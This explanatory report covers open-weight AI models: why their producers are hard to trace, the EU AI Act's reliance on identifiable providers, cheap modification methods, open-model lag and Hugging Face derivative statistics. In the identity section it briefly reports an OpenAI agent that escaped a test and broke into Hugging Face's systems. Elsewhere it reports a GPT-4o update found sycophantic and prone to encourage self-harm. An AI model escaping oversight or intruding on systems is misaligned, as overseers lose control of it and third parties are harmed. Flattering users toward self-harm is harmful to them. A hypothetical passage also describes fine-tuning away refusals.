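# Small and Open-Weight AI Models and the Difficulty of Tracing Their Producers

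## What are open-weight models, and what does it mean to trace their producers?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Whoever trained it has published its weights, the numbers that training produced, so others can use the model, change it and share the changed version, often under a pseudonym. AI laws mostly place duties on a model's producer, the person or company that made or changed it, and assume that officials can find that producer. Officials often cannot find the producer of an open-weight model, or can find only one of several.

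### What a release contains

A language model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. Nearly all of them are weights, which set how strongly one value in the calculation influences the next, and people often use "parameters" and "weights" interchangeably. In training, a computer runs the model over a large body of text, compares its guess at each next word with the actual one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the guess. Llama 2, which the American company Meta released in 2023, was trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and came in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, according to Converge Digest's *Meta releases Llama 2 LLM* (2023). The 7 and 13 billion versions are small models, which have up to about 30 billion parameters and run on a single consumer or workstation graphics card.

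The weights of a closed model stay on its owner's servers. Users send requests over the internet and get answers, so the owner can see what each account asks, cut an account off, or replace the model overnight. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a closed model to a helper people can reach only through a company, and an open-weight model to one they take home.

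Companies often call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates what they have shared. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires an open-source AI system to include the parameters, the complete code used to train and run it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Users must also be free to use it for any purpose. Meta (2023) described Llama 2 as open source, but the model does not meet the Initiative's later definition because Meta released just the weights and some starting code, and its acceptable use policy ruled out certain uses. The European Union's AI Act excuses openly licensed models from some paperwork if they pass a looser test. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the licence must allow people to use, modify and distribute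 the model, and the weights and basic information about architecture and use must be public. The test does not require the training data or the training code, which would best show how someone made the model.

Open-weight models also differ in their licences. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) notes that some Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, carry the standard Apache 2.0 software licence, while Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a modified licence with extra conditions for very large commercial deployments.

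Most people get these files from a model hub, a website that hosts models for download. Hugging Face is the best known, and ModelScope is a Chinese counterpart. An uploader creates an account, posts the files and usually writes a model card, a page describing what the model is and where it came from.

### From a leak to a licence

In July 2022, before Meta announced its first LLaMA model, a volunteer research effort openly released BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. LLaMA, announced on 24 February 2023, showed how little control a company keeps once the weights are out. Meta gave them only to researchers it approved case by case, under a non-commercial licence. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a download link for the whole model on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful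 Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta appeared to be sending takedown requests, and the code-hosting site GitHub took at least one copy offline.

That did little to contain the model. In June two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive about it. Their letter, reproduced in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023) from Senator Josh Hawley's office, asked among other things what the company had done "to track the distribution, repurposing, and end use of LLaMA". Meta could presumably have named the researchers it had approved, but nobody could have identified everyone who had the file.

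Six weeks later, on 18 July 2023, Meta widened access by releasing Llama 2, including its weights, under a licence that allowed free research and commercial use. The model was available through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, Hugging Face and other providers. Meta reported more than 100,000 access requests for the first model and argued that openness was also safer, since many outside developers could find and fix problems.

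An open-weight release has "no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel put it in *Beyond the Binary* (2025). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show how this differs from a closed release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside testers found the new version sycophantic and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. Had testers found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month when the paper appeared, OpenAI could have corrected its own page but not the copies already downloaded. A licence gives the owner limited control, because the owner must first find whoever broke it and then have some power over them. *Beyond the Binary* cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes,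 which Meta's terms forbade.

### One model in four pairs of hands

In this example, the first release is real and the later steps are invented. Meta publishes Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. A hobbyist using a pseudonym on a model hub fine-tunes it, training it further on a small set of chosen texts so that it chats more freely and refuses fewer requests. A second user quantises the hobbyist's version, storing each weight with fewer bits. This shrinks the file from about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to about 35 at 4 bits, small enough to fit on one workstation graphics card. The second user posts this copy under another account name, and a small firm downloads it and builds it into an app that answers household questions. The app tells a customer to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas.

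A regulator would start with the firm, since the firm has customers and a registered address. Officials would want to know which model is in the app, which version it is, where the firm got it, what the firm tested, and whether other customers have had similar answers. The firm may not know which model is in the app. Legal 500 points out that customers often do not know what is inside the products they buy. Software makers' inventories of a product's components also often omit the AI models in it. If the firm bought the app's engine from a contractor, it may never have heard of Llama 2.

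Although the second user only made a file smaller, officials would want to know which file that user started from, whether anything besides the number format changed, and whether the user checked that the compressed model still behaved like the original. They would also ask what happened to the hobbyist's model card, if there was one. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) treats lost or outdated documentation as normal for models that have been modified and re-released several times.

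The hobbyist matters most if the fault lies in the fine-tuning. The relevant questions are then which texts they used, whether they removed the model's refusals on purpose or by accident, and whether they warned anyone. Answering these questions requires knowing who and where the hobbyist is. Although anyone can download the files with one click, learning the uploader's name requires the hub's cooperation, and the hub may have only an email address.

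Meta is easy to find and can explain what data it used, how it tested the model and what its licence allowed. But it has no record of what strangers did to the weights afterwards, and it cannot withdraw a file stored on the firm's own machine. The regulator can therefore easily reach Meta and the firm, but someone between them may have made the decisive change. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often result from many stages of modification and redistribution across several jurisdictions, which makes it harder to settle who is accountable for a harm.

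### Lineage, attribution and identity

"Where did this come from?" can mean three things in the cleaning-products case, and each needs its own evidence.

A model's lineage is the chain of base models it descends from, a base model being one that somebody altered to make another. The lineage of the firm's file is the hobbyist's version and, before that, Llama 2 70B. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes completely if the file changes at all. Hashes therefore can't match a model to its base after fine-tuning or quantisation, since both alter the weights. Notes from the uploader help only if the uploader is honest. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), a paper on verifying lineage, lists both weaknesses and so examines the weights instead. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) also examine the weights in *Who Built This Model?*, comparing more than 110 pairs of open-weight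 models to distinguish those with independent origins, those from the same series and those that share a base. These tests need the file, so the regulator has to get it from the firm first.

Attribution means identifying which model produced a given output, sometimes from the text alone. *Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns how text from each family of models typically looks, then picks the family that best fits a new text. When both the subject matter and the model versions differed from those it had learned on, it was right 74.27% of the time, nine percentage points better than the strongest rival method. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested whether five leading models could name the source of texts from 34 models without a list of candidates. It reports that the task is getting harder as models come to write more alike.

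Identity means the natural or legal person behind the model or its use. Technical evidence often does not supply that person's name and address. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem for AI agents, programs that use a model to send messages, browse websites and act on their own. In 2026 an OpenAI agent that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but nothing in the traffic pointed to OpenAI, and the link emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations met. The paper proposes planting a distinctive signal in something the agent will read, then asking the company that hosts the model to search its logs for that signal, which leads to an account. Small open-weight models make it easy for operators to run a model on their own machines, where no vendor has such logs, and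 the method explicitly excludes that case.

Answering one of the three questions may not answer the others. A lineage test could prove that the firm's file descends from Llama 2 70B, but the regulator would still know nothing more about the hobbyist. Meta's name would be on the report, though Meta did not remove the refusals. Conversely, officials know who the firm is from the first day, but not what model it runs. Attribution can also mislead a regulator about lineage, because one model can write like another without descending from it. A developer can train a model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation, without using the other model's weights. Ko and colleagues' system identified the known teacher of every distilled model they tested. This is useful for detecting distillation, but a regulator who took the result as evidence of lineage would wrongly conclude that the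 teacher's weights had been copied.

Pictures and video raise the same difficulty. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* that a fingerprint, a feature that marks a model or its output, may identify a family of generators, and an authenticated service record may narrow the source to one deployment. Neither identifies the person who published the image, who may not be the person who generated it. Jia and colleagues advise investigators to stop at the narrowest level that the evidence justifies, which in the cleaning-products case might be "a Llama 2 derivative, author unknown".

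### Why the rules need an addressee

Even if the regulator establishes that the answer came from the firm's copy, that the copy descends from the hobbyist's version of Llama 2, and that the hobbyist is an identifiable student, officials would still have to decide who owed which duty. They would have to ask whether Meta should have foreseen the fine-tuning, and whether the student or the firm should have tested the result. These are legal questions that no test on the weights can settle. Under the AI Act, much depends on who counts as a "provider", the Act's term for whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. An individual who releases a model for free can be a provider, since the European Commission's guidance covers both individuals and free models. Whether fine-tuning is enough to make someone a provider is a separate question.

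Each of the Act's tools for general-purpose models, those that can do a wide range of tasks, works through that provider. The provider must draw up a technical file on training, testing and evaluation for the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, and give separate information to firms that want to build on the model, subject to the exception for openly licensed models. Officials can request more information from the provider under the European Commission's *Article 91*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explains that providers outside the EU must generally appoint a representative inside it, so that officials have someone to contact.

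Incident reports follow the same pattern. The Act requires providers of models it classes as posing systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, under a provision that the law firm Mishcon de Reya also reprints. But a provider can report only the incidents it hears about. Nobody has to tell Meta about the poisonous gas, and the firm in the example may not know that the chain leads back to Meta.

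Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, officials may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the provider is unknown, they have nobody to send the request to. Even if a known provider agrees, deletes its own upload and asks the hub to remove copies, a firm that has already downloaded the model can keep using it.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a provider can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, but the Commission must first send it preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. If the provider is known only by a username on a model hub, the Commission cannot serve those findings in a way that would stand up in court, and it has no turnover figure to use in setting the fine. The route open to the small firm also depends on being able to reach the provider. Since July 2026 the Commission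 has offered a complaint form to firms that build on a model and believe its provider has broken the rules, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The complainant must give its own name and contact details, and enough information for officials to assess the alleged infringement. The firm with the household app could give its own details, but it might be able to identify the provider only by the account name from which it downloaded the file.

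## How does a small developer get a capable model, and what does it cost?

Small developers mostly get capable models by starting from someone else's. The hobbyist in the household-app example started from Llama 2, which Meta had already trained. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the first and very long stage of training. Changing a finished model costs a tiny fraction as much. Developers modify models by fine-tuning, usually with a shortcut called LoRA, and by distillation, quantisation and merging, often using several of these on the same model.

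### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning repeats the training loop on a smaller scale, using a few hundred to many thousand example conversations. It produces a file of the same size with slightly different numbers throughout.

The main obstacle is memory. A model with 7 billion weights needs 14 GB just to run at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. To train every weight, the usual method also stores the latest correction for each one and two running averages of past corrections, for a total of four numbers per weight, or 56 GB, before counting the text being processed. A top gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 GB.

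Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, avoids most of this. A language model stores its weights in large tables called matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix W and trains a small correction, the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA instead of W.

A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a size that occurs many times in Llama 2 7B, holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 values, so training adjusts 131,072 values, or 0.78% of the number in W. Multiplying B by A gives a full-size matrix of corrections to W. A reduces the 4,096 numbers that enter the layer to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096, so the correction can respond to only 16 features of the input. That is usually enough to change a model's tone, answer format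 or tendency to refuse requests, but it is often too little to teach a large body of new facts, in which case developers raise the rank or train all the weights.

If the developer corrects four such matrices in each of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers, training adjusts about 16.8 million values, as many as one of the original matrices holds. The file of corrections, called an adapter, takes about 34 MB at 16 bits, while the model takes 14 GB. Since W never changes, the developer can also store it at 4 bits during training. Llama 2 70B then takes 35 GB, which leaves room for an adapter on a workstation card with 48 GB.

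AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* says such an adaptation takes hours on a single high-end card. Research groups often use more cards. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) describes LoRA training at rank 16 on eight H100s, Nvidia data-centre cards with 80 GB each. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a rental price of $2.49 per card per hour for late April 2026. At that price, the eight cards cost about $20 an hour.

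An adapter does nothing without its base model, so whoever shares one normally has to say which base it fits. But the developer can also compute W + BA once and save the result as an ordinary full-size model. Many users find that more convenient, and the file's format doesn't show that anyone used an adapter.

### Distillation

Fine-tuning needs good examples, and paying people to write them is slow and expensive. In distillation, the examples come from a stronger model, the teacher. The developer collects prompts, sends them to the teacher, throws out the bad answers and fine-tunes a smaller model, the student, on the rest. The teacher can be a closed model, although the big companies commonly forbid this in their terms, and some accuse rivals of doing it on a large scale.

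The examples can be very cheap. The project with the eight H100s used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to write practice conversations in which a model calls software tools. At Microsoft's cloud prices for that model, each conversation costs about 1.5 cents, including the cost of the rejected ones, so 5,000 would cost about $75. A comparable project used GPT-4, whose tokens cost about 13 times as much.

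Distillation can improve a model a lot. In benchmark data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B answered 47% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a version it had fine-tuned on answers from its much larger R1 model, and that version scored 62%. DeepSeek is not a small developer, but anyone can download the distilled model and build on it.

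Claims for some smaller projects go further. Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) lists Qwythos-9B, whose developer trained it on 500 million tokens of output from Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable models. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose by 34 points. The gain is probably not all new knowledge, since models learn so much in pretraining. Part of it may come from the model learning to lay out its answers in the way the test expects. A hobbyist could afford the same amount of data from an open model, since 500 million tokens of output cost $300 at gpt-oss-120b's price.

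### Quantisation

Llama 2 70B shrinks from 140 GB to 35 GB when each of its 70 billion weights is stored in 4 bits, or half a byte, instead of two bytes. A program splits the weights into small blocks, picks a scale for each block and rounds every weight to one of 16 values on that scale. If the values are 0.02 apart, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.14. The scales add a little to the file, and a running model also needs memory for the conversation.

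At 4 bits per weight the rounding errors are usually small enough that the model behaves much like the original, but they grow quickly below that. An ordinary computer can do the conversion without any training, though some methods run a few sample texts through the model to choose better scaling factors.

The most extreme compression so far is Prism ML's Bonsai-27B, released in July 2026 at 1.125 bits per weight. According to Hugging Face, it takes 3.9 GB instead of 54, writes about 44 tokens a second on a laptop and keeps about 90% of the original's benchmark scores. That average doesn't show which abilities suffered, so whoever compresses a model has to test it again to find out. The second user in the household-app example may well have skipped this test.

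### Merging

A developer can merge two or more models that share a base by combining their weights position by position, which needs no training data. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.56 in a version for medical questions and 0.48 in a version for French. Averaging the two versions gives 0.52. Adding both changes to the base, +0.06 and −0.02, gives 0.54. An ordinary computer can do this for billions of weights because it is simple arithmetic on the model files.

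Averaging two versions of a model works because both started from the same numbers and have not moved far from them. If two companies each train a model from scratch, the numbers at the same position will have unrelated roles in the two models, and averaging them produces nonsense. Even with a shared base, the outcome is hard to predict, so people try many combinations and keep the ones that score well. A model chosen this way may descend from several strangers' fine-tuned versions, and nobody may have examined any of them closely.

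### What the low cost figures leave out

Headlines about a strong model built for a few thousand dollars usually refer to the cost of adapting an existing one. The table below compares some of those costs with the cost of training a model from scratch. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) gives the figures for the three models whose costs cover only post-training, the stage after pretraining in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and work through problems. The Puro-2B figures come from *Puro-2B* (2026), and the nanochat figures come from the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Meta reported the GPU hours for Llama 2 70B. The dollar amount assumes about $1.18 per GPU hour, the rate implied by DeepScaleR's bill, and Meta's real cost in 2023 was probably higher.

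| Model | What the compute paid for | Card hours | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (2023) | The whole model | 1,720,320 on A100s | About $2 million |
| Puro-2B (2026) | The whole model | 22,514 on RTX 5090s | Within $5,090 |
| nanochat (January 2026) | The whole model | About 24 on H100s | About $73 |
| MiniMax-M1, 456 billion weights (2025) | Post-training only | 258,000 on H800s | $535,000 |
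| VibeThinker-1.5B (2025) | Post-training only | About 3,900 on H800s | Under $8,000 |
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion weights (2025) | Post-training only | 3,800 on A100s | About $4,500 |

A small developer can train a whole model for about $100 or less, but the model is weak. Willison's *nanochat* describes the first version of a chatbot-training kit that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in October 2025. Four hours of training on eight rented H100s, at a cost of about $100, produced a model that could hold an almost coherent conversation. By January 2026, three hours were enough to beat GPT-2, which had cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019, roughly 600 times as much.

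*Puro-2B* is more impressive. Its title compares the result to Qwen2-1.5B, a small Alibaba model from 2024, and the team trained the model on gaming cards. A lab with eight such cards would need to run them continuously for nearly four months. The budget works out to only about 23 cents per card-hour, so a lab that pays a higher rate or has to repeat a failed run would spend more for the same model.

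The post-training figures are accurate, but they leave out the cost of the base model. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* puts VibeThinker's post-training cost at 1/30 to 1/60 of what was spent on DeepSeek's R1 ($294,000) and MiniMax-M1 ($535,000), and all three figures exclude the base model. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of R1's base model cost about $5.6 million, so post-training added about 5%. VibeThinker also started from an existing base model, which its makers did not have to pay for.

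*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* argues that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, mostly selects among approaches the model already has and adds little new ability. If that is right, a few thousand dollars can buy so much because the money brings out ability that somebody else's pretraining had already produced. With small budgets, how well developers use the money seems to matter more than how much they spend. DeepScaleR scored only 31.5 on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics contest on which MiniMax-M1 scored 74.6. VibeThinker, with less than twice DeepScaleR's budget, came close enough to the large models that its makers no longer see size as an inherent barrier to reasoning.

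Low figures often also leave out failed attempts, data preparation and people's time. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* counts more carefully than most. The hours it reports for its own method include both the final training and the trial runs used to choose one of the method's settings.

### How far behind open and small models are

People usually measure the lag of open-weight models in months behind the frontier, the most capable models of the day. Epoch AI measured it with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

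That test is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in 5% of the resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the gap grew to six months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by this measure open models have fallen slightly further behind.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, got a similar figure using a different method. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla compared models by the length of the tasks they can finish with a 50% success rate, measured in human working time. Closed models can finish tasks that take experts 8 to 12 hours, and open models reach the same level about 4.4 months later.

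The newest figures come from the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, who compares old and new models on the same version of a benchmark index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that he finds most major open models two to six months behind the frontier on the day of their release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in early December 2026, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier, while Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind. Raschka's numbers should be lower than Epoch's, because he measures the gap on release day, when an open model is closest to the frontier, while Epoch also counts the weeks until the next open model comes out.

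Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, instead compare how long open models took to catch up with closed ones in three periods. In 2023 Llama 2 70B scored 39.9 on their combined measure, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models closed that gap in July 2024. They took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and 4.8 months to pass Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with every period, but they have only three periods and chose new benchmarks for each, partly by personal taste.

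The lag looks longer in some fields, such as hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute measured it in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 the leading open model.

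A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability if the best models have just improved sharply. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model in cyber skills at its release, yet "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps AISI had recorded, and AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

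All of these measurements concern the best open models of any size, which a small developer usually cannot run. The file for Moonshot's Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, nearly 50 times the memory of an RTX 5090 graphics card, and Mozilla lists a serving set-up of 64 or more accelerators for it. On Mozilla's chart of what fits on which hardware, the best open model for one server scores 52.6, 10 points below the top, and the best for a single card scores 40, 23 points below. Even a model that fits on one card may need hardware most people can't afford. Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, needs a data-centre card and at least 180 GB of memory.

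In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, which then cost under $2,500, could run models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. In its data, LG's EXAONE 4.0, whose 32 billion weights take about 16 GB at 4 bits, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. Epoch cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

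That caution applies to large open models too. Epoch notes that they tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and Cloutier and colleagues describe how companies can climb a public benchmark by building practice tasks that closely resemble it. Kimi K3 beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own combined score, but their firm still prefers Fable for daily work, partly because the software around it is better. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, on an earlier Mozilla report, lists reasoning, finding information in very long documents, and complex agent tasks as areas where closed models still lead. Closed companies also hold back some of their best models, which no public comparison includes.

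### What a small developer still cannot do

A small developer cannot train a base model anywhere near the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the training would take at least 1.6 million H100-hours and cost about $4 million at the April 2026 rental price. The full cost would be higher, because real runs reach only part of the peak speed and this figure leaves out every experiment before the final run. Epoch's estimate of the operations used to train GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 11 times higher. Hugging Face (2026) notes that the gap in computing power between large closed-model companies and the open community still limits what the community can build.

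Small developers therefore depend on a few large companies to keep publishing base models. Meta partly stepped back in April 2026 when it released Muse Spark, its first closed model, according to AI Central, which also reports that five other major labs were still releasing strong open models. When a company stops publishing, its old models fall further behind every month, and fine-tuning can only partly make up the difference.

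Developers who want to use one of the largest open models can rent access from a hosting company. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run of its network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Unlike running a model on their own hardware, renting leaves a company with a customer account and perhaps logs.

Small developers also cannot find out much about what their base model was trained on. AI Central points out that without the training data, nobody downstream can identify its sources, check it for bias or judge whether it infringes copyright. If a regulator asked what went into Llama 2, the hobbyist could describe only the few thousand conversations used for fine-tuning and would have to refer the regulator to Meta for the rest.

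## How many open-weight models are there, and who makes them?

In August 2026, Hugging Face published a report on its own hub, which then held 2.96 million public model repositories, up from 2.43 million at the start of the year. A repository is a download page with its files, and it usually holds one model in one format. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that 85.6% of the repositories had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. That is about 2.5 million repositories with few downloads and about 44,000 with nearly all of them. The number of repositories had passed three million by 30 November, when Hugging Face published its next report, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

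The hub gained 530,000 model repositories in seven months, or about 2,500 a day, which would make it hard for any authority to inspect each one. Spending an hour on each would take more than 300 inspectors working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

Large companies account for only a small part of this growth. The AI Wire reports that the chip makers AMD and Nvidia published the most new open models in 2026, more than 200 each. If a hundred companies had each published 200, they would have produced 20,000 repositories, under 4% of the growth. The rest must come mostly from small firms, researchers, students and hobbyists. Hugging Face had 13 million users in 2025, and it reports that developers with no company or institution behind them accounted for 39% of that year's downloads.

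### Copies of copies

Much of what these people upload is modified versions of other people's models. The most copied family is Alibaba's Qwen. Constellation Research quotes the August report's count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of 2026. Alibaba says it has released more than 460 Qwen models (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*), so there are roughly 330 derivatives for each original.

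Google's models came next, with 82,506 derivatives. Unsloth was third. The report describes it as a community account that publishes quantised models and versions prepared for fine-tuning, many of them made from Qwen. Thousands of developers therefore start from a copy that an intermediary has converted, so their uploads are at least two steps from the company that trained the model.

Estimates of the size of the Qwen family vary with who counts and how. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives, or more than 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. Alibaba's own figure in August was over 300,000, twice Hugging Face's. Alibaba may be including models on other hubs, such as its own ModelScope, or using a looser definition. By the end of November Hugging Face's count had passed 170,000.

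Conversions to GGUF show the repackaging most clearly. GGUF is a file format for llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on ordinary computers. Converting a model means rewriting its weights in that format, usually with quantisation. The AI Wire reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models on the hub, of which Qwen itself published 54, or fewer than one in 500. Those 54 may well have more downloads each than most of the others. Someone who searches the hub for a Qwen model to run on a laptop will still mostly find files made by strangers, and can't tell from the official release whether a stranger changed anything else during conversion. The number of repositories that declare the GGUF format grew by 464% in seven months.

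### Family trees

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped how such models descend from one another. They collected the public records of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. In these records, uploaders can tag a model with the name of its parent and the kind of change made (fine-tuning, quantisation, an adapter or a merge). They used these tags to link each parent to its children. The links form a tree when each model has a single parent. Merged models have two or more, so the main analysis leaves them out.

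One of their examples is the tree of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM. The tree had 147 members over five generations. IBM's model had 18 direct derivatives, 5 fine-tuned and 13 quantised. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had derivatives of their own, so the other 128 models all descended from those two. A fault in either could have passed to dozens of models whose makers never worked directly with IBM's original.

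Most trees are wide and shallow. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 fine-tuning links across the hub, 40,922 chains of three generations and 10,965 chains of four. Each model in a tree has at most one parent, so these are also the numbers of models with a recorded parent, grandparent and great-grandparent. About 79% of the fine-tuned models are therefore one step below a model with no recorded fine-tuning parent, and only about 6% are three or more steps down.

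The same tables contain 119.8 million pairs of siblings, meaning models fine-tuned from the same parent. That is an average of about 1,250 siblings per fine-tuned model, though a few parents with thousands of children pull the average up. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most children of all kinds combined. Some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations.

The wide, shallow shape of the trees helps regulators, since most known fine-tuned models are close to a base whose maker is probably easy to find. But the trees contain only the links that uploaders chose to log. The 191,072 fine-tuned models with a recorded parent are about a tenth of the hub. Many of the rest are adapters, quantised copies or original models, but an unknown number are derivatives whose makers left the tag empty, and those look the same as originals. Laufer and colleagues also treat the different sizes in a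 company's range as separate families, since they have no logged link, even where the same team trained them. They expect merging to make families harder to separate. If it becomes common enough, nearly every model on the hub could be connected to every other, and a model would often belong to several families.

### What a download measures

The claim that 1.5% of repositories cover nearly all use assumes that downloads measure use, but they do so only roughly. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) defines a download as any request to the servers that hold a model's files. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* notes that one person or automated tool can therefore generate several downloads, and that some file formats lead to double counting. Software teams often have a program download a model again every time it tests their code. They prefer small models for this because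 they load quickly, so the practice inflates the figures for small models most.

The most downloaded models are rarely the ones that worry lawmakers. The AI Wire gives the example of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a tiny model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare them. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. The roughly 1,500 prominent language models that Lambert and Brand track, including the main Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek releases, had just over 3 billion downloads combined in more than two years. Models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads on the hub, and models above 100 billion for 1%. According to Hugging Face, the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million.

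Download counts also leave out private repositories, copies that people pass to each other directly, and downloads from other hubs such as ModelScope. The leaked LLaMA files of 2023 began to spread on a forum, where no hub could count them. Lambert and Brand note that a company can download a model once and run a large service from that copy. Cloud firms do the same for their customers.

Lambert and Brand find that all their usage data correlates strongly with downloads, though some of their figures suggest a looser relationship. They collected data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to companies hosting the models. Meta's share of OpenRouter's traffic to open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter reports only the ten busiest models each month, so "zero" means that no Llama model made the list. Yet Llama gained about 150 million downloads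 between September 2025 and March 2026. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27.2% of the traffic by January 2026 without a matching number of downloads.

Published totals can also be hard to reconcile. In March 2026 Hugging Face wrote that about half of its models had fewer than 200 downloads. With more than 2 million models on the hub, that left about a million with 200 or more. The August figure of 85.6% leaves only about 426,000. A lifetime total can't fall, so unless Hugging Face removed more than half a million fairly popular models in between, the two reports must have used different definitions. The August figure is easier to believe because it agrees better with earlier research. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) looked at 348,181 models on the hub and found that over 70% had no downloads, while 1% accounted for 99% of downloads. In *Economies of Open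 Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) count 2.2 billion downloads for 851,000 models over the five years to August 2025. That is hard to reconcile with 1.55 billion for a single model in seven months of 2026, unless the counting differs or the growth was extraordinary.

### Would it be enough to watch the popular models?

One hub hosts three million models, but 1.5% of them account for nearly all downloads. A regulator could therefore focus its supervision on those and ignore the rest.

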